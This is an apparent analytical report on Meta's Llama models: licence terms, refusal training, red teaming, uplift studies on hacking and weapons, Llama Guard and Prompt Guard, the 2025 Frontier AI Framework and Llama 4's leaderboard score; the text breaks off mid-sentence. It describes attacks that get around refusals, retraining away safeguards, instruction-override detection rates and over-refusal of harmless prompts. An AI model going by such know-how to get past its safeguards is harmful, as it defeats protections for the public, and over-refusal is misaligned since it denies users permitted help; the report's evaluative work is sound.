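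In practice, the licence protects Meta's commercial interests better than it protects the public, because Meta can most easily enforce terms when breaches are publicly visible. It can check whether a company with a billion users has launched a Llama product, or whether a website shows the required words "Built with Llama". Meta can't see a fraudster using Llama to write messages on a laptop, and a fraudster is unlikely to worry about breach of contract.

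The policy still has some effect on safety. Many people use Llama through hosting companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which can set their own terms and close accounts. Banks, hospitals and other companies with lawyers generally read the terms they agree to. The restored ban on removing safety measures also gives Meta a clear reason to ask hosting sites to take down versions of Llama 4 with the refusals removed.

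Meta also trained its models to refuse some of what the policy forbids. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the policy's prohibitions with the risks Meta tried to reduce in Llama 2 through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model according to people's judgments of its answers. The two lists correspond closely. The refusals work without Meta monitoring how the models are used, but downloaders can remove them with further training.

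None of this answers the senators' main objection. Meta says that its licence balances open access with protections against misuse, and that outside researchers help it improve the models. If those researchers find a flaw in Llama 2, Meta can fix it in Llama 3, but people abusing Llama 2 can keep using it. How much this matters depends on how much damage they could do with the model, which the licence does not change.

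### Looser, tighter or neutral

The table classes each change by its likely effect on safety, whatever Meta's reason for making it.

| Change | Date | Effect on safety | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leaks | Mar 2023 | Looser | Vetting no longer kept anyone out, though Meta had not chosen this |
| Open download and commercial use | Jul 2023 | Looser | Meta gave up vetting for a stronger model, and could not reverse the decision |
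| Detailed list of forbidden uses | Jul 2023 | Neutral | Meta named more crimes but dropped the ban on removing protections |
| Limit of 700 million users | Jul 2023 | Neutral | It excludes companies by size, not by the danger they pose |
| Permission to train other models on answers | Jul 2024 | Neutral | Anyone seeking a harmful model could already retrain the weights |
| EU exclusion from multimodal models | Sep 2024 | Neutral | Europeans could still use the models in other companies' products |
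| US national security exception | Nov 2024 | Slightly looser | Meta allowed uses that it lists as risking death or injury, but only for users it can identify |
| Weapons laws named, ban on removing safety measures restored | By Apr 2025 | Slightly tighter | Meta gained clearer grounds to act against public copies, but not private ones |

These changes do not track how far behind Meta was. The largest by far was opening Llama 2 to almost everyone in July 2023, when Meta was about 13 points behind GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. This fits Clark's suspicion that a trailing company would compete on openness. But Meta was almost as far behind when it released Llama 4, yet it kept the licence and slightly tightened the use policy. It lifted the ban on training other models with Llama's answers when it was within a point of the frontier. Being behind may have been one reason for opening Llama 2, but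 there were others, including a leak that had already made the old rule useless and Meta's interest in having other companies build on its models.

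## Safety testing before release, from LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Meta could best judge how much damage people could do with a downloaded model before releasing it. For LLaMA, in February 2023, it ran four automatic benchmarks. By the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it was running experiments on whether a model helped people break into computers or plan a chemical or biological attack. Muse Spark scores 26 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the strongest model Meta tested in 2024, so reassuring results from that year provide little reassurance about Muse Spark.

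### LLaMA's four benchmarks

Meta tested the first LLaMA for toxicity, bias and truthfulness on standard public benchmarks, so it could compare some of the results with those of other models (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*).

Meta's researchers tested LLaMA for toxicity by having it complete about 100,000 sentences, and an outside company's software scored each completion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The largest model, with 65 billion weights, averaged 0.128. When the researchers asked the models to be polite, respectful and unbiased, the three smaller ones became less toxic, but the largest model's average rose to 0.141.

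One of the two bias tests measured how often the model gave a stereotype a higher probability than its opposite. A model with no preference would score about 50. LLaMA averaged 66.6, slightly better than GPT-3's 67.2, but on religion it was 10 points worse than OPT, an earlier Meta model. The other test measured how often the model could tell whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people at work. The largest model got 72% of the "he" sentences right, but 63% when the answer was someone in a job that men rarely do. On a separate test, it gave truthful answers to 57% of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, against 28% for GPT-3.

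Touvron and colleagues wrote that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks associated with these models". They described no red teaming, no tests involving weapons or hacking, and no training to make the model refuse requests. They also gave no score that would have stopped Meta from releasing the model, so the results probably did not affect the decision. This amount of testing was defensible for a model meant for approved researchers, some of whom might study its biases. But Meta was relying on the approval process for safety, and that process failed within a week.

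### How Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse

Meta built Llama 2 for the public and released it in two forms. The base models only continue text. The chat models, called Llama 2-Chat, were trained further, or fine-tuned, to answer questions and refuse dangerous ones.

Nearly all the safety work went into the chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that they chose not to filter toxic text out of the training data. They wanted the base models to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. On a benchmark of toxic language, the 70B base model gave toxic answers 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest LLaMA. The researchers advised developers not to use the base models without substantial safety training of their own.

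The safety training of the chat models had three steps:

1. Annotators wrote prompts that might draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe and helpful answer the model should have given. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful conduct, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. Meta trained the model on these pairs. It stopped after a few thousand, because the model was already writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator.
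2. Annotators wrote more dangerous prompts, compared several of the model's answers to each, and picked the safest. Meta used their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers for safety. It then adjusted the chat model towards answers with high scores.
3. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous prompt, which usually produced a safer answer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Because this sometimes made good answers vague, Meta kept the new answer only if the reward model scored it higher than the old one.

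Meta also checked whether safety training made the model less useful. It trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 ordinary helpful answers, adding between none and all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose with each increase, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant. Meta's own reward models did the scoring, so the check was not independent. The version trained on all the safety data wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

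After this training, the 70B chat model gave toxic answers 0.01% of the time on the toxicity benchmark, down from 24.6% for the base model. Its truthfulness score rose from 50 to 64, still well below ChatGPT's 78.

### Red teaming and the withheld 34B model

Meta had more than 350 employees, contract workers and outside vendor staff red-team Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They worked in small teams, each focused on one kind of risk or style of attack, and rated how dangerous each resulting conversation was. Meta then used the conversations to train the next version of the model.

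Touvron and colleagues measured progress by how many prompts each person found per hour that made the model break the rules. For the 7B model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Each new version also resisted, on average, 90% of the successful attacks from earlier rounds. These figures show that the model got harder to break for people working by hand for an hour at a time, but not how it would hold up against someone with weeks to spend. The red teamers also judged only answers in English.

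Some red teamers checked whether the models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta reported that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated", but gave no numbers and did not describe the tests. Meta ran the red teaming over several months, so it must have begun before the senators' letter in June and can't have been a response to it.

To compare Llama 2 with other chat models, Meta wrote about 2,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most raters gave it a 1 or 2. The Llama 2 chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and Falcon, and lower than those of two other open models, MPT and Vicuna. Falcon's rate (3.88%) was close to that of the 34B Llama 2 chat model (4.45%), partly because Falcon's answers were only a sentence or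 two long and so had less room for harmful content. Meta also wrote the rating rules, and warned that its content standards probably favoured its own models.

Meta withheld the base and chat versions of Llama 2 34B. Touvron and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they were delaying the model's release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team", but it does not appear among Meta's later releases.

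The published scores give no clear sign that the 34B chat model was dangerous. It was the most truthful of the four sizes, at 67.2, and was toxic only 0.02% of the time. It was also less capable overall than the 70B model that Meta released on the same day, so withholding it could not have kept any serious new capability from the public. The decision does show that Meta treated red teaming as a condition of release while it was well behind GPT-4.

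Delaying the 34B Llama 2 model did Meta little harm, since it could still offer developers a smaller model and a larger one. About a month later, it published *Code Llama* (2023), which describes a family of programming models that includes a 34B version and reports that version's truthfulness, toxicity and bias scores. Meta did not explain how much red teaming would have been sufficient, so nobody outside the company could check whether the other three Llama 2 sizes had received enough.

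### Llama 3.1 and the hacking experiment

By July 2024, Meta had a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with almost 50 times as much computing as the largest Llama 2. Meta described its safety tests in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which calls the July models "Llama 3".

Much of the safety work on Llama 3.1 extended what Meta had done for Llama 2. Meta had more than 4,000 test prompts for each language or skill, and measured both safety violations and wrongful refusals. It found that training a model to be safe in English did not reliably make it safe in other languages, so it collected safety data for each one. It also tested long documents and web search, which gave attackers new ways to get around refusals. Meta hid the names of the rival models in its results because outsiders could not repeat its private tests.

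The uplift studies were new. They tested whether a model's answers to dangerous questions would help the person asking, which a refusal test doesn't measure.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the full design of the hacking study. The participants were 62 Meta employees, 31 experienced in offensive security and 31 with technical backgrounds but no such experience. Each person spent an hour trying to take control of a practice computer using a search engine, then an hour on another computer using a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B, without being told which model it was. The researchers randomised which computer came first. They divided each attack into four steps, from finding out what the target was running to gaining full control, and checked participants' reports against records of what they had typed.

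| Group | Steps completed with the model | Time per step with the model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (31) | 39, against 32 without it (22% more) | 9 min 12 s less | 0.34 |
| Experts (31) | 6% fewer than without it | 1 min 44 s less | 0.75 |

Neither difference in completion was statistically significant. The novices' gap had a p-value of 0.34, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. No novice completed all four steps, with or without the model.

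The study makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for this kind of task, but does not rule out a smaller one. With 31 people in each group and wide differences in skill, only a large effect could have reached significance, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. If the model helped novices complete 22% more steps, this study would probably have missed it. A benefit of that size could matter for a model that anyone can download.

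Everyone used the model in the second hour, so they may have applied what they learned in the first, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Some may also have been tired or short of time by then, which would make it look less helpful. The practice computers were among the easiest on the site that supplied them, and every participant worked for Meta. Wan and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the overall difference came from the model, chance or bias. Elsewhere in the paper they called the uplift "negligible", which is a stronger claim than their results support.

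The researchers also let Llama 3.1 70B and 405B run commands without human help in a simulated ransomware attack, 20 and 23 times respectively. Both models found the services running on the target, but every attempt to break in failed. Meta did not train the models further for the task or give them more sophisticated software, and Wan and colleagues wrote that attackers who did so might be more successful.

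### The chemical and biological study

Meta designed its other uplift study with specialists in chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use the internet, and the others also had Llama 3.1, which could run calculations and search both the web and hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded into the system. Experts then scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and chance of success.

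Meta found no significant benefit from the models, whether it looked at all the teams together, the 70B and 405B models separately, or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. After discussing the results with specialists, Meta judged that there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would make chemical or biological attacks more likely.

This study was stronger than the hacking study in one respect, since it compared different teams and nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier attempt. The model also had extra tools, which made the test more demanding than one in a plain chat window.

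However, Meta published much less about the results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give the number of teams, their scores or the size of any difference. Meta wrote that a preliminary study had confirmed the sample was large enough, but without the figures an outsider can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed. The separate results for each model and scenario add little reassurance because each is based on fewer teams. It is also unclear whether the teams used a version of the model that could refuse their requests. If it did refuse, the study partly measured Meta's safety training instead of the model's knowledge.

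Planning is also only part of an attack. Someone might write a poor plan in six hours and a much better one in six months, and a written plan does not show whether the people who wrote it could carry it out in a laboratory. For the same reasons, a significant result would not have proved that the model made a real attack more likely either.

Meta did not publish in advance what result would have stopped the release, so it seems to have used the study to inform its judgment rather than to apply a fixed rule.

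### Llama Guard and the other separate safeguards

Meta also gave developers programs to run alongside its models. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced the first that December. Llama Guard was a 7B Llama 2 model that Meta had retrained to classify both users' requests and a model's responses. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a paper on testing models in Albanian, explains that developers could change its list of forbidden subjects for their own products.

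With Llama 3.1, Meta released Llama Guard 3, which checks requests and answers for 13 kinds of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, as well as the misuse of tools that run code. Across Meta's tests, it reduced violations by 65% on average. In English, checking both requests and answers reduced violations by 86% but roughly doubled wrongful refusals. Checking only answers reduced violations by 75% and increased wrongful refusals by 25%. A children's education company and a security research firm might reasonably choose different settings.

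Two smaller programs dealt with other problems. Prompt Guard looks for text meant to override a model's instructions. It caught more than 99% of such attacks in test data similar to its training data. Attacks hidden in outside documents are harder to recognise, and it caught only 71% of them. Code Shield checks the code a model writes for known security weaknesses before it goes into a product.

Wan and colleagues sensibly treated these safeguards differently depending on who was at risk. They took the safeguards into account when judging the danger to developers and their users, because they expected honest developers to run them. They tested the models without the safeguards when judging what an attacker could do to other people, because an attacker with a private copy can leave them off.

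### Retraining and the marginal-risk reply

The main objection to relying on these tests is that anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

Meta replied with the marginal-risk argument, which compares the help a model gives an attacker with what the internet and existing models already offer. The argument holds even if someone removes the model's refusals, as long as the model then gives little extra help. Meta therefore had to test models without refusals, which it did in the hacking study and in its phishing tests, where a model tries to persuade someone to open a malicious file or reveal secrets.

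The phishing results support Meta's case. Wan and colleagues had several models try to deceive simulated victims, and another model judged the attempts. Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B, which people could already download, did significantly better than Llama 3.1 405B. This suggests that Llama 3.1 gave attackers no phishing ability they didn't already have, though the victims were also language models, so the results may not apply to people.

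The case is weaker for finding and exploiting flaws in software. On a set of very small programs, Llama 3.1 405B did better than every other model tested, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). Meta therefore could not say that one of the other tested models was already as good. It argued instead that the improvement was modest, that real programs are far larger, and that ordinary security tools did just as well. Those points are reasonable, but they are about how capable the model was rather than whether it added anything.

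If every developer compares its new model with the latest one from another developer, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. Llama 3.1 405B became part of that baseline for later models. Comparing a model with web search alone avoids this problem, and Meta did so in both of its human studies.

A test on release day also can't show how dangerous the weights will be later. People may find better ways to use them, or stronger open-weight models may make them irrelevant. Qwen2.5-72B caught up with Llama 3.1 405B within two months, so some of the added risk from Llama 3.1 probably did not last long.

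### Did testing grow with capability?

The table sets Meta's published testing against its score gap on Epoch's index.

| Model | Score gap | Training to refuse | Red teaming | Tests of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Feb 2023 | Unknown | None described | None described | None described |
| Llama 2, Jul 2023 | 12.8 | Chat models, mainly in English | More than 350 people | Weapons and hacking, with no figures |
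| Llama 3.1, Jul 2024 | 1.0 | Several languages, long documents and web search | Specialists, number not given | Two uplift studies, plus phishing, autonomous hacking and software flaws |

Meta went from no red teaming for LLaMA to several months of it for Llama 2. Capability explains only part of this change, since Llama 2 scored just 4 points higher than LLaMA. Meta probably expanded testing mainly because it was opening Llama 2 to almost anyone.

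The models' growing capability better explains the tests Meta added in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was the first Meta model that might realistically have given serious help with hacking or weapons. Governments were also asking for such tests. Wan and colleagues cite the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments on AI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among their reasons for choosing which risks to measure.

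Meta's fullest testing therefore coincided with its smallest gap, but this is weak evidence that catching up made it more careful. Llama 3.1 was also its newest and strongest model, and three releases aren't enough to separate these effects. Llama 2 is more informative because Meta was far behind when it released that model. A company reducing testing to catch up would be unlikely to recruit 350 red teamers, or to hold back a finished model because they had run out of time. At least in July 2023, being behind did not lead Meta to test less than it had before.

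Meta did not become more open about its testing at the same rate. In 2023, it published the number of red teamers and how quickly they broke the model. In 2024, it published the hacking study in detail and released the automated tests for others to run. But it left out the size and scores of the chemical and biological study, which addressed the worst harm it had considered.

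## The 2025 Frontier AI Framework and how it treats a trailing developer

On 3 February 2025, Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, its first written rules for holding back a dangerous model. Meta would sort each covered model into one of three risk levels and would not release those in the upper two. The level depends partly on what other developers' models can already do. Meta could therefore judge a model safe enough to release because a rival had already released something similar, even if it would have withheld the same model had it come first.

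### The promise Meta made in Seoul

Meta wrote the framework to keep a promise it made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The others included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless safeguards reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not reduce its risks enough.

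The companies also agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, to give examples of intolerable situations, and to tell the public how they were applying their frameworks. They accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

Meta published its framework about a week before the French summit. When it agreed in Seoul to set thresholds, its best model was about 6 points behind GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. By the time it published the framework, Llama 3.1 405B was almost 14 points behind OpenAI's o1. Falling behind doesn't explain why Meta adopted thresholds, since it had agreed to them while it was closer to the frontier, as had the leading companies. But falling behind could have influenced the wording.

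Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the framework, opens with a defence of open release, calling it "essential for cementing America's position as a leader". Meta intended to keep publishing weights under the new rules.

### From a planned model to a release decision

The procedure in the framework runs from planning to release:

1. Staff compare the planned model with Meta's own models and other developers', looking at expected abilities, intended uses and computing needs. They pick a "reference class" of comparable models, which helps them decide what tests and safeguards the new one needs. If they expect the model to go well beyond the frontier, they also work through the new dangers it might create.
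2. They consult a list of catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. To be on the list, an outcome must be plausible, devastating, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill.
3. For each outcome, they use one or more threat scenarios, which describe how an attacker might use a model to bring it about. Each scenario comes with "enabling capabilities", the skills a model would need.
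4. They test an early version of the model for those skills. If it lacks any of them, training continues and staff keep checking. If it has them all, they test whether it would actually let somebody carry out the scenario. They may also run an uplift study.
5. They assign the model to the moderate, high or critical level.
6. They judge the residual risk once safeguards are in place. Senior leaders then approve the release, or ask for more tests or more safeguards.

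Meta listed six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons.

| Outcome | What the threat scenarios describe |
|---|---|
| Automated break-in at a well-protected company | A complete attack, from entering the network to theft or ransom, for much less than criminals charge or in a short time |
| Automated discovery and use of serious software flaws before defenders can fix them | Finding flaws that would take expert teams a month or more |
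| Widespread economic damage from scams | Running a whole scam automatically, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money |
| Known medium-impact weapons within reach of people with low or moderate skill | Small groups gain the knowledge, or the practical laboratory ability, for complex work |
| High-impact biological weapons, comparable to known ones, within reach of skilled groups | A well-funded group produces a known agent in quantity, or makes a lesser one as harmful |
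| High-impact biological weapons with new properties | A group with extensive resources develops one meaningfully faster |

These are demanding tests, especially in cybersecurity. A model that did nine-tenths of the work of breaking into a company but left the rest to a human hacker would not complete the first scenario. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, thought the cyber outcomes set a very high bar. The Center for AI Policy, a US group that campaigned for AI regulation, objected that every outcome involved a person misusing a model. The group thought it was strange to ignore what AI agents might do on their own, since experts expected agents, which act with little supervision, to be a major trend that year.

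### Moderate, high and critical

| Level | What the model would do | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release it, with safeguards suited to the test results and the kind of release |
| High | Give significant uplift, but not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario | Not release it, restrict it to a core research team, and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
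| Critical | Uniquely enable a scenario, when safeguards cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development and restrict it to a few experts |

Meta delays the release of a model rated high-risk until the safeguards work. It also wrote that it would weigh benefits against risks when deciding how to release any model below the critical level, including high-risk ones, which fits poorly with a flat ban on releasing them.

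A critical rating starts an investigation. A model that completes a scenario doesn't necessarily make the catastrophe possible, because an attacker may face obstacles that the scenario left out. If Meta's staff find such obstacles, they add them to the framework as new scenarios and test the model again, which can lower its rating to high. Meta can therefore change its rules after a model has been rated critical. This is reasonable when the original scenario was incomplete. A high rating still keeps the model inside Meta, but it lets development continue.

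Stein-Perlman saw an easier way to avoid stopping. Because the critical level depends on the "proposed deployment context", Meta could propose a narrower deployment, or cite safeguards strict enough to make the model safe but much less useful. He took the framework to mean, roughly, that Meta would not publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and that any paid access would be reasonably hard to abuse.

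Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, was pleased with the framework and said it committed Meta to more than he had expected. He worried, though, that the high and critical levels might draw "a distinction without a difference". The levels overlap because most of Meta's scenarios include a condition about cost, time or skill, such as a scam that costs much less than the black market charges. Making scams cheaper counts as uplift, and once they are cheap enough, the scenario itself becomes possible. The levels do differ in principle, because a model might help with several steps and still leave the attacker unable to finish. But it could be very hard to tell which level applied from a test with a few dozen people.

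### Expert judgment instead of numbers

Meta did not say how much uplift is "significant". In footnotes, it wrote that the science of testing was not robust enough for "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift" and that no fixed set of scores could show whether a model had enough of the enabling capabilities. Experts, including outside ones "where appropriate", would discuss the evidence, and senior managers would approve the final assessment.

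Leaving out a numerical limit was defensible, because Meta's 2024 hacking study had been too small to detect a modest benefit and the tests couldn't have supported a precise limit. It was also normal. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that xAI and the start-up Magic emphasised quantitative benchmarks "unlike most others". Meta could still assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, as the Seoul commitments required, but without a number, people outside the company couldn't use published test results to check which level the model belonged in.

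Meta based its thresholds on outcomes and asked how far a model would help someone bring them about. This was less common than using capability thresholds, which a model reaches when it can do a specified dangerous task. Most developers used those for biological risks, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meta said its approach was meant to avoid treating a model as dangerous just because it had a skill that can also be used for good. Outcome thresholds do have that advantage, but they also make it easier to take rivals' models into account. Unlike a model's ability to do a task, how much it helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has, which can include other developers' models.

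### Where rivals' models enter the rules

In the introduction, Meta limited the framework to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The UK government had used the same phrase for the Seoul commitments, so all 16 companies had agreed to rules that left out weaker models. In the appendix, however, Meta defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities, without "match". This may have been careless drafting, but the difference matters for a developer close behind the leader. Llama 3.1 405B was within a point of the best rival when Meta released it, so it would have met the introduction's definition but not the appendix's. Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points behind and probably met neither.

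The limit also moves as the frontier does. Maverick scored higher on Epoch's index than any model that existed when Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so it would have been a frontier model then, but it wasn't one by April 2025. A company could keep releasing stronger models without the framework ever applying, as long as another developer stayed ahead. Meta could still apply the framework to a weaker model, and it described the framework as only one part of how it governs AI.

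Rivals' models also affect how Meta measures uplift. The appendix defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". In its 2024 studies, Meta had compared Llama 3.1 with internet access alone. Giving the comparison group a rival's model would raise that group's score and make Meta's model look less helpful. Stein-Perlman called this a loophole because Meta could release a dangerous model if an existing model, as deployed by its developer, was similarly dangerous. Meta did not say whether it would compare its model with closed ones, whose safeguards limit attackers, or with downloadable ones. In its 2026 framework, Meta rewrote the "net new" condition to exclude general-purpose AI from the existing tools.

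The critical level depends most on rivals. Under Meta's definition, a model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model could still count as unique if an attacker could do the same thing with a stronger model from someone else, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon. Meta's definition suggests that it could not, at least when the attacker could get hold of the other model or the experts, because the scenario would occur anyway.

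Even while trailing, Meta could reach the critical level if it published the weights of a slightly weaker model while the leading models were closed and their safeguards held. Attackers could retrain Meta's model, and it might be the only one they could use for the scenario. Meta promised to consider the form of release and how attackers might enhance the model, so its staff would have had grounds to reach this conclusion.

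### An invented example

In this invented example, 10% of novices who attempt a dangerous task succeed without AI, 30% succeed with a rival's public model, and 32% succeed with Meta's new model.

| Comparison group | Success in that group | Success with Meta's model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 32% | 22 points | 3.2 |
| Rival's public model | 30% | 32% | 2 points | 1.07 |

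Meta's model triples the success rate of one baseline, a gain of 22 points, and adds only 2 points to the other. Meta set no threshold for significant uplift, but its experts would probably consider only the first gain significant. The model would then be high-risk under the first baseline and moderate-risk under the second, so the choice of baseline would decide whether Meta released it.

The baseline would also determine whether a study could detect an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 22-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 50 people in each group, compared with about 8,400 for the 2-point difference. On the rival's baseline, almost any study Meta could run would therefore find no significant uplift, even if the real effect was 2 points.

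Now suppose the rival's model is closed and refuses most of these requests, so only 12% of novices succeed with it. If Meta publishes its model's weights and attackers train the refusals away, the model adds 20 points. The two models might still score nearly the same on a general benchmark.

### Whether a small difference justifies a release

Meta's baseline can be defended on the grounds that it measures what Meta's own decision would change. If 1,000 novices tried a task, 100 might succeed without AI, 300 with a rival's model and 320 with Meta's. Withholding Meta's model would prevent 20 successes, and everyone with a legitimate use for the model would lose it. A comparison with no AI would attribute 220 successes to Meta's model, although 200 of them would have happened anyway with the rival's. If Meta used only that comparison, it could never release a model as capable as one a rival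 had already made public, even though withholding it would protect almost nobody.

This defence is sound for a single decision if attackers can use the rival's model on the same terms, but it weakens over a series of releases. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the success rate by 2 points, the rate climbs from 30% to 50%, and every release passes. Two developers could also release similar models in the same month and each cite the other, even though together they had raised the rate from 10% to about 30%.

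The benefit of withholding a model can also change after release. If the rival's model is closed, its developer may fix the problem a month later, and attackers' success rate with that model might fall back towards 10%. Attackers with copies of Meta's weights would still succeed 32% of the time. Withholding Meta's model would then have prevented about 220 successes among later attackers, but a study on release day would have estimated only 20.

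The defence was therefore strong for Llama 4, which was weaker than the downloadable DeepSeek-R1. But Meta could have used both baselines by adding a third group to its studies, which its framework allowed but did not require. A comparison with the best downloadable model would show what the release added, and one with no AI would show how much help attackers now had in total.

The first round of tests could also miss a high-risk model. Staff check that a model has all of a scenario's enabling capabilities before they investigate further, and the Center for AI Policy objected that a model could help with one important step and escape the threshold. The objection is partly right. Such a model could qualify as high-risk under Meta's definition, which refers to significant help with key tasks, but it might never get the tests that would show this. The Center also pointed out that no US law required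 Meta to follow its own framework, and it called for binding independent evaluations.

### What Meta published about Llama 4

Llama 4, Meta's first major release under the framework, came out two months later with a model card, a short description that developers publish alongside a model's weights. The card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, covers both released models, Scout and Maverick. Its section on critical risks covers weapons, child safety and cyberattacks.

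Meta reported that it had used expert-designed tests on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to see whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors", but it did not give the result. For child safety, which the framework doesn't cover, Meta said that a team of experts had assessed the models' answers and that it had extended its tests to several languages and to prompts with multiple images.

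Meta's staff worked out which skills a cyberattack would require and tested Llama 4 and unnamed "peer models" for them. The tests covered automated attacks, the discovery and use of software flaws, and harmful automated workflows. Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not introduce risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This was the only finding it gave on any of the six outcomes in its framework, and it published no scores to support it.

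Meta probably followed part of the framework's procedure. The Llama 4 model card refers to threat modelling, threat scenarios and catastrophic outcomes, all terms from the framework. But its safety sections don't mention the framework or give Llama 4 a risk level. Meta presumably considered the models moderate risk, because it released them.

Llama 4 was better than its predecessor at skills the framework treats as warning signs. Meta had listed graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry as an enabling capability, and had said that good coding ability would normally lead it to test for cyber risks. By Meta's own figures, Maverick answered 69.8% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, against 49.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, and scored 43.4% on a coding test, against 27.7%. These tests don't measure the ability to help an attacker, but the higher scores are a reason to publish at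 least as much evidence as before. The Llama 4 card has nothing comparable to the uplift studies and figures for harmful answers Meta published for Llama 3.1.

*The Llama 4 Herd* describes a new safety program, Generative Offensive Agent Testing, that imitates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. After complaints from developers, Meta also tried to make the models refuse fewer harmless requests and sound less preachy, but it gave no figures to show whether they still refused dangerous requests as often.

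Meta appears never to have published a technical paper on Llama 4, although it published long ones for LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The only paper linked from the model card is from 2022 and is about the carbon footprint of training. *The Llama 4 Herd*, an independent paper from January 2026, nine months after the release, pieces together a technical description from Meta's announcement, the model cards and hosting companies' documentation.

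The lack of detail went beyond safety. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores what Meta disclosed about Llama 4, gave the company 7 points on the first 27 items, which cover training data and computing. Meta got a point for naming the software that collects its web data, for example, but none on the item about which public datasets it had used.

Meta began publishing regular accounts of its risk assessments only in 2026, when it assessed Muse Spark and introduced its "new Safety & Preparedness Reports". These would include test results and Meta's reasons for releasing a model. Meta called the reports new, so it probably had no equivalent for Llama 4.

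Meta may have published less because it tested less, or it may have run the tests and kept the results private. Only less testing would mean that it had become less careful about the model itself, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that happened. Meta probably broke no written promise, because the framework's rules and the Seoul commitment to public reporting both applied only to frontier models, and Llama 4 was too far behind to be one. There is no sign that Meta consciously relied on this exemption, since it never said that Llama 4 was outside the framework. It could have argued in a paragraph that the release added little risk, but the model card contains no such argument.

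## Llama 4 and the leaderboard version that was not released

Meta published little about Llama 4's safety, but it promoted a performance score that outsiders could check. A score of 1417 on LMArena put Maverick, the stronger of the two released models, second among all chat models. Meta got that score with a version of Maverick that it never released. Within a week, LMArena tested the downloadable version and ranked it 32nd.

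Performance claims are part of Meta's release standard, and misleading ones can waste a company's time and money. A company that picks an open-weight model pays to run it and often trains it further, so it may discover a poor choice only after weeks of work. Misleading claims can also make a developer harder to trust on safety. Outsiders can rerun most benchmarks, but they usually can't repeat a developer's private tests on weapons or hacking. If a developer reports scores from one version and releases another, readers have reason to ask which version it tested for safety.

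### How LMArena turns votes into scores

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a university project. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie.

Counting wins would produce an unfair ranking, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a strength and looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most likely. LMArena then puts the strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where the difference between two scores gives the chance of winning:

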